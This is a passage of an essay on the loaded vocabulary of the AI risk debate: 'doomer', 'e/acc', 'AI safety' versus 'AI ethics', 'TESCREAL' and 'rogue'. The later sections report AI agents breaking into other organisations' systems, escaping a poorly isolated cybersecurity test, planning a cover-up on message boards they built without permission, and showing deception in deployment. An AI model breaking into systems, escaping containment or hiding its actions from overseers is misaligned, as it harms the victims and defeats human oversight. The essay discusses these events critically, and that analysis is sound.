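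The word "doomer" is not purely an insult. In 2023 Alexander published a post titled "Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)", in which he put the risk at about one in three and compared his estimate with higher ones. The title implies that he is a doomer to some degree. It also treats being one as a matter of degree, like a probability, which partly answers the complaint about identity. Some people who work on AI risk in Berkeley also use the word without hostility. But that doesn't make it neutral when an opponent uses it.

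### "Accelerationist", "e/acc" and "decel"

Roger Zelazny used "Accelerationists" in his 1967 novel *Lord of Light* for characters who want to share advanced technology with ordinary people. The British theorist Benjamin Noys brought "accelerationism" into political theory in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010). He used it to criticize a line of French thought from the 1970s, which held that the way beyond capitalism was to intensify it. Left-wing writers then adopted the name for themselves, most prominently Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek in a 2013 manifesto. White supremacists separately used it for the plan of hastening society's collapse through violence.

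The word has a different meaning in the AI debate, where an accelerationist is someone who wants AI developed faster and with few restraints. It is now an ordinary political description. Basu calls Trump an "AI accelerationist", and in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (2026) he refers to an "accelerationist AI doctrine". Supporters of the policy can accept the term, since they want speed. A reader who knows it from reports on terrorism might find it more sinister.

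A few pseudonymous Twitter users coined "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in 2022. The best known of them called himself Beff Jezos, and Forbes identified him in 2023 as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good. Donors in that movement have paid for much of the work on extinction risk from AI. Supporters of e/acc identify themselves by putting "e/acc" after their names on Twitter.

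The joke name "effective accelerationism" keeps the word of praise from "effective altruism". Nobody favours ineffective altruism, so "effective" is one of Bentham's eulogistic words. Whether the altruism or the acceleration has good effects is the point in dispute, so effective altruists had used the device first. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) avoids it by saying he favours rationality and effective altruism "in their original, lower-case versions", which lets him approve of helping people efficiently without endorsing everything the movement does.

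E/acc also has a founding metaphor, the "will of the universe", which its 2022 principles say the movement follows. The phrase refers to a tendency in thermodynamics towards civilisations that capture and use more energy. Physicists can dispute whether this tendency exists. Even if it does, the universe does not want anything, and a natural process can still be bad for the people caught up in it. The word "will" makes a physical trend sound like an authority that it would be foolish or wrong to resist.

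In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave these ideas a much larger audience with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which lists Beff Jezos among its patron saints and endorses accelerationism by name. According to the magazine Prospect, its underlying argument is that AI will save lives, so people owe it to future generations to develop it faster. Andreessen went further and called deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". Stated neutrally, the claim is that some people will die because of a delay. Supporters of delay have to take this seriously and weigh it against the deaths they think delay would prevent, but the word "murder" makes that weighing look indecent. Prospect reports that Andreessen also attributed a "nihilistic wish" for fewer people and more suffering to his opponents, including people concerned with "tech ethics" and "risk management".

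"Decel", short for "decelerationist", is the movement's name for such opponents. It describes a policy, slowing AI down, whereas "doomer" describes a forecast. The word sounds contemptuous partly because it rhymes with "incel", internet slang for resentful men who cannot find a sexual partner. The label covers both someone who wants a worldwide halt and someone who wants a month of testing before each release, although the second might be happy with rapid progress once the tests are done.

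### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

In August 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, posted on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported the post at the time, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces it. Because Sacks gave reasons, it is fair to try the substitution test on his sentence. A rough version in neutral words is "Some people predicted that the leading AI model would improve itself so fast that it left all the others behind and became a superintelligence, and this has not happened."

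Sacks still had an argument. He pointed out that the leading models scored about the same on benchmarks, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were developing different strengths. None of this should have been true if one model had been pulling far ahead of the rest. As things stood that summer, the evidence therefore counted against one scenario, a sudden take-off by a single system, though Sacks admitted that the situation could change.

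"The Doomer narratives" covers more than that scenario. A person can expect AI to become dangerous slowly, or expect the danger to come from many systems at once. Sacks also had a reply to this, borrowed from the investor Balaji Srinivasan. He said that several models of similar ability should produce a balance of power. That may be right, but it is a prediction about how the systems will behave and needs its own argument. Competition did not prevent the incidents Futrelle describes from summer 2026, when agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems. In the main OpenAI case, about 1,200 agents coordinated the attack.

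Eva Roytburg (2025) reports, in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, that Sacks has since accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with a billion dollars behind it of turning the public against AI. The phrase adapts Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex" and makes a set of donors and charities sound like an arms lobby. By September 2026 Trump was calling the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax", and Sacks was telling CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that "this is becoming a panic". The two words do not fit together very well, because a hoax needs someone who knows the story is false, while people in a panic believe it.

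In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston reverses the accusation, arguing that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the attacks on people who warn about AI. He is an advocate on the side under attack, but he concedes that well-funded groups are spreading the message about AI risk and that they deserve scrutiny. Funding on either side can explain why the public hears a claim so often, but it cannot show that the claim is false.

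### "AI risk deniers"

The other side's label is "AI risk denier", which people were already using in arguments on Twitter before The Nation put it in the headline of Futrelle's article in September 2026. Most readers know "denier" from "climate denier" and "Holocaust denier", where it means someone who rejects what the evidence has established, so calling someone an AI risk denier assumes that the question is already settled.

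A neutral version of the headline "Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers" might be "People who doubted that AI was dangerous now have strong evidence that it is." Futrelle's evidence includes the break-ins, agents that planned a cover-up on message boards they had built without permission, and researchers who resigned from AI companies with public warnings. He is answering progressive critics who dismissed such reports as marketing, and he asks how an employee who attacks his company while resigning could be advertising it. The argument is strong against those critics. He adds that even if no AI ever goes rogue, criminals could direct a similar swarm at a water system.

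The argument does not establish that AI will probably cause extinction, and someone who doubts that prediction also risks being called a denier. In the same month, Zack Korman (2026) argued in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that the real danger from AI is mundane, using an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal as evidence. He plainly does not deny the risk that Futrelle documents. But he also uses a slanted metaphor when he accuses AI companies of a "fixation on a coming machine god". The phrase treats a prediction about technology as a religious delusion, much as Schopenhauer's opponent of religion calls it "superstition".

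### Pinker and Alexander

The autumn's longest exchange over doom began on 20 September 2026, when Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate and wrote, "I think you've done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous." Pinker declined six days later in his open letter. He said he admired Alexander and had never called him names, but he stood by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous". He added that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

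The distinction is sound, but "doomer scenarios" is an awkward phrase for it because a doomer is a person, so the phrase identifies a story by the sort of people who tell it. "Most of the scenarios in which AI kills everyone are preposterous" would have made the same point about the idea alone. The change would not have weakened Pinker's case, since he had arguments. He argued, for example, that the scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can grow until it becomes omniscience, whereas any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

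Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that he needed no such theory, because GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, later models will be more intelligent still, and nobody has given a good reason why the improvement should stop just short of human ability. His reply meets the objection about omniscience, but getting from a machine that is cleverer than people to one that kills them takes further steps. He did not object to the word "doomer", and supplied the words "Doomer scenarios have" in brackets when he quoted Pinker's argument. He also used strong words himself, calling Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable", which is openly a judgement of Pinker's conduct.

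Pinker returned to the subject on 23 November with a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). It opens with "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander helped to write. In one of its endings, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. By those figures, Alexander thinks humanity will probably survive, though few readers would guess that from the word "doomer".

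The essay's subtitle promises to explain "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". This gives the work Pinker accepts a respectable name and names his opponents' position after a catastrophe. But someone who tries to stop AI from killing people would also say that he works on safety, however likely he thinks extinction is. Both men could accept a subtitle that distinguished preventing particular harms from predicting extinction, though the same person can do both.

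Without the labels, Alexander and Pinker may not be far apart on policy. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical letter in Rand's voice, Hollis Robbins (2026) tells them they agree that the machine is dangerous and should be regulated but not banned. Satire is not the best authority on anyone's position, but the subtitle of Pinker's first letter does grant that "the dangers of AI are real". They disagree about how likely the worst outcome is and what intelligence can do.

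### An attempt at a neutral map

NPR ran a guide to the factions on the day Pinker published his first letter. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, Katie McQue (2026) describes the dispute as being among "a range of competing voices and ideologies" and rejects the idea that it has two opposing sides. The six people pictured with the article support her view. "Doomer" roughly fits Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who warns of extinction, and "accelerationist" roughly fits Sacks. Neither label fits Gebru well, or Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who wants limits on AI and disagrees with Sacks about it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is even harder to place because he is building the technology while calling for a slower pace.

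Dropping the two-sided picture removes more bias than giving the two sides politer names would. The headline still has to name the dispute, and it uses "the AI safety debate". Gebru, who is known for her work in AI ethics, might not agree that she is in that debate.

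## "AI safety" and "AI ethics"

"Safety" and "ethics" are both words of praise, and the people who work under these names mostly chose them. Unlike "doomer", neither name is an insult, but each can make the people it leaves out look bad. A listener may assume that everyone outside AI safety neglects safety, or that people who work on AI safety rather than AI ethics are indifferent to right and wrong.

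### What the two names cover

AI safety and AI ethics differ mostly in emphasis, according to Häggström (2024) in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. Work on AI safety concentrates on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future prospects, especially from systems powerful enough to compete with people for control. Work on AI ethics concentrates on present systems and on problems such as bias, deepfakes, privacy, copyright and energy use. Häggström, a mathematician, says he has contributed mostly to the safety side. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thought the two terms were near synonyms until he went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022 and learned that the two communities "despise each other".

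Both AI ethicists and AI safety researchers study how opaque models work. Ethicists call this transparency and want the people affected by a model's decision to understand it, while safety researchers call it interpretability and hope to find dangerous goals before a model acts on them. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, add that both groups want stronger regulation and doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously.

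Bristow and colleagues also criticize both names. "Ethics" is misleading because concern for people in the distant future is itself an ethical view. Using "safety" to refer only to extinction implies that discrimination by a police system is not a safety issue for the people it harms.

Many writers divide the two fields into "near-term" and "long-term" concerns, which are worse labels than "AI ethics" and "AI safety". Bias will probably still be a problem in thirty years. Häggström notes that a leading 2020 forecast of when AI might rival humanity had a median about three decades away, whereas by 2024 many estimates were under ten years. The terms also carry a judgement, since "near-term" can suggest short-sightedness and "long-term" can flatter people who apply it to themselves. It is more accurate to name the harm, such as biased hiring software or an AI system that its operators cannot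 stop.

### How far the two groups work together

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, 2025) measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5% of the selected papers matched keywords from both fields. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category.

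Other results in the study make the fields look less separate. Of those authors, 51% had themselves published work that matched both sets of keywords. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields, so contact seems to depend on a few people. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few authors have very many co-authors.

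Their evidence on distance is better. Within five co-authorship links, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels. The gap is real but moderate, and co-authorship cannot show whether the two groups read each other's work.

### Who may use the word "safety"

People worried about extinction have a fair but not exclusive claim to the name "AI safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini say in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the habit of reserving the phrase for catastrophic risk is as old as the phrase. But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper that set much of the field's technical agenda, was about accidents caused by poor design, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase.

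As the name "AI safety" spread, companies and officials applied it to many other things, including offensive answers from chatbots, so Yudkowsky gave it up. He and others complained that people were also broadening "alignment", the term they had used instead. His substitute, "AI notkilleveryoneism", was deliberately clumsy, because a company can call a politer chatbot "safer" but can hardly present it as progress in notkilleveryoneism.

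The new name describes the movement's goal more plainly than "safety" does, but it is still one of Bentham's eulogistic names, because nobody is in favour of killing everyone. It makes the movement's critics sound monstrous, even if they merely doubt that AI could kill everyone.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the wide meaning of "AI safety", on which research belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation as well as on bioterrorism and loss of control. Ordinary usage supports them, since a factory's safety inspector checks the handrails as well as the boiler. Their main argument is practical. The boundaries of a field affect which projects get priority and which experts governments listen to, so a narrow definition can exclude people who know how to prevent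 harm. They leave some questions in AI ethics outside AI safety, including those about legitimate power and justice for people whom AI has already harmed, because these are not chiefly about preventing harm.

Their proposal resembles one of Stevenson's persuasive definitions, but they announce the change of meaning and give reasons for it, which a reader can reject. One objection is that a wide name lets a company evade a question about uncontrollable systems by reporting progress on making chatbots less rude. With a narrow name, the company could instead evade a question about biased hiring software by describing its research on extinction risk.

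### The renamed institutes

In 2025 two governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. In February, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It added that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected to the exclusion of bias. Three days before the change, Vice-President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Other critics therefore saw the new name as a gesture towards the Trump administration, an interpretation that the timing fits but does not prove.

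In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as an end to censorship and regulation that had used national security as a pretext. Critics took it as a retreat from safety. The centre's stated tasks still included testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, so its work changed less than the new name suggests. The word "innovation" helped to recommend the change, though politicians in Bentham's day used it to discredit proposals.

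The British change did not end research on loss of control either. *'Going rogue'* (Ahmed, August 2026) reported the institute's finding that AI agents had shown autonomy and deception in the real world "without specific prompting". Most people who work on AI safety would call that a safety finding. The clearer loss was to AI ethics, since the government had said the institute would not focus on bias.

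### Ghost stories, deck chairs and "TESCREAL"

Both camps use harsher language for each other's concerns than for each other's fields. Häggström quotes the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker, who called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Bristow and colleagues report that people on the safety side have dismissed bias and discrimination as "pet issues", and that some worry that working only on such harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Calling the risk a ghost story assumes that AI could not cause a catastrophe, while the Titanic comparison assumes that it could.

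Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several of these movements hope that technology will carry people beyond their biological limits. Rationalism here refers to an online community devoted to better reasoning, and longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share members and ideas, have roots in eugenics, and help to explain the race to build AGI. They introduced the acronym to a live audience in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

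The theory groups people who fear superintelligence with people who want to hasten it. Gebru describes a similar mixture of fear and hope at Anthropic and OpenAI. In an interview with the Chinese news outlet Eastmoney, *“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), she says both companies talk as if they were creating a "machine god" that will solve everything in the right hands and bring disaster in the wrong ones.

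People the acronym covers reply that it lumps together distinct ideas. They also say that preventing an AI disaster is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe, and this second point is hard to answer. If a eugenicist warns that a dam has cracked, the people living below it still need it inspected. The history of the movements may matter for other questions, such as whose idea of a good future a company is trying to build. But answering the warning itself with "that is TESCREAL" is an example of Stratagem 32, which puts a claim into a hated category, and it works even on listeners who don't know what the letters stand for.

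Gebru also objects to the phrase "slow down AI", which her opponents in both camps take for granted. She says that talking about speed presupposes a single path, on which companies build ever larger models. She would like small organisations to develop small models for particular tasks. Her point applies equally to "accelerationist" and "decel", since both words describe how fast someone wants to go but not in which direction.

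Critics can also take over the other side's vocabulary. The title of Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), another interview with Gebru, keeps the alarm in "existential risk" but applies the term to avoiding oversight, which may be a serious wrong but does not by itself end humanity. The word "real" serves the same purpose as "deeper" in Stevenson's example of the uneducated friend with deeper culture.

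### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

In that interview, Gebru complains that company leaders market their systems as "superintelligent" while lobbying to regulate themselves. Other critics share this complaint. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, says that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who sees a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

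People who call extinction risk a "distraction" claim that attention to it reduces attention to present harms, and they imply that it deserves the attention less. A fire alarm interrupts a meeting, but nobody calls it a distraction if the building is burning. Researchers can test the first claim without deciding whether the danger is real.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some groups saw five headlines with short introductions, about either catastrophic risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Across the experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was, and how large its impact would be.

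The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms rose by 0.18 points. The main sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where the rated impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The fall narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051), and the third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce it.

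Hoes announced the paper on social media by saying that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom". The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects strongly to the phrase, which treats the danger as fiction. It still accepts the result, reasoning that any bias Hoes had would have favoured the opposite finding.

The experiments tested individual readers, who could worry more about one thing without worrying less about another. A funder with a fixed budget cannot spend more on one thing without spending less on another, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result does not settle questions about funding, agenda-setting and regulators' attention. Häggström points out that attention to one danger from AI could reduce institutions' resources for the others, but may also enlarge the budget for all of them. He cites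 a study by Grunewald, who found that attention and resources for AI ethics grew in 2023 after a surge of publicity about extinction. ChatGPT's success could have caused both the publicity and the growth. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the distraction argument, including its claim about legislation, and finds the argument largely unsupported.

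This evidence counts against a general crowding-out effect, but it does not settle Gebru's narrower charge that warnings about extinction help companies escape regulation. On 29 September 2026, Trump and AI executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, which she called a performance. Testing her explanation would require knowing what rules officials would have imposed if the executives had never mentioned extinction.

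### Rogue agents and fallen bridges

The dispute over responsibility is also a dispute over metaphors. When AI agents entered other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, many reports said they had "gone rogue". Scientific American used the phrase for an OpenAI agent that hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rogue elephant has left its herd and a rogue trader has broken his bank's rules, so the phrase suggests an agent that used to obey and then chose not to. This shifts the blame to the model, and the company that built it begins to look like a victim.

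Ahmed finds this convenient for the companies, since the people involved seem less responsible once the public believes that agents act on their own. He has the same objection to saying that models "escape". In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, similarly blames the company for neglecting basic engineering practices. Gebru says that the models did what OpenAI had trained them to do, and that people should ask why the testers failed to isolate them.

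Critics who think this way prefer the comparison to a badly built bridge that collapsed. After a collapse, investigators ask who did the calculations, who inspected the work and who opened the road, not what the bridge wanted. This metaphor places responsibility on the builders and suggests remedies that people already understand, such as building codes and liability.

The bridge comparison also hides the fact that an AI agent that meets an obstacle may try a different route, while a bridge does not search for another way to fall when engineers brace a weak point. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos explains that models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless trained otherwise. A tester who thinks only of bridges might check that a barrier is strong enough but not what the agent will do when it meets one. Gebru's phrase "faulty, unreliable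 systems" has a related weakness. If the models did what OpenAI trained them to do, they were alarmingly good at their task, and the fault was in the training or the test.

A plain description of the Hugging Face case might be: "OpenAI trained models to exploit security weaknesses and tested them without isolating them properly. While pursuing the goal of the test, the models entered another company's systems without its permission." This covers what the company and the models did, and leaves the two camps to argue about how much blame OpenAI deserves and whether later models will be harder to contain.

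Even the word "rogue" does not excuse the company. After the rogue trader Nick Leeson brought down Barings Bank in 1995, official investigators also blamed the managers who had failed to supervise him. A company that expects its models to do things nobody ordered has all the more reason to isolate them. Some officials did not excuse the company either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that fifteen Republican state attorneys general had told OpenAI that it may have broken the law and instructed it to keep its records of the incidents.
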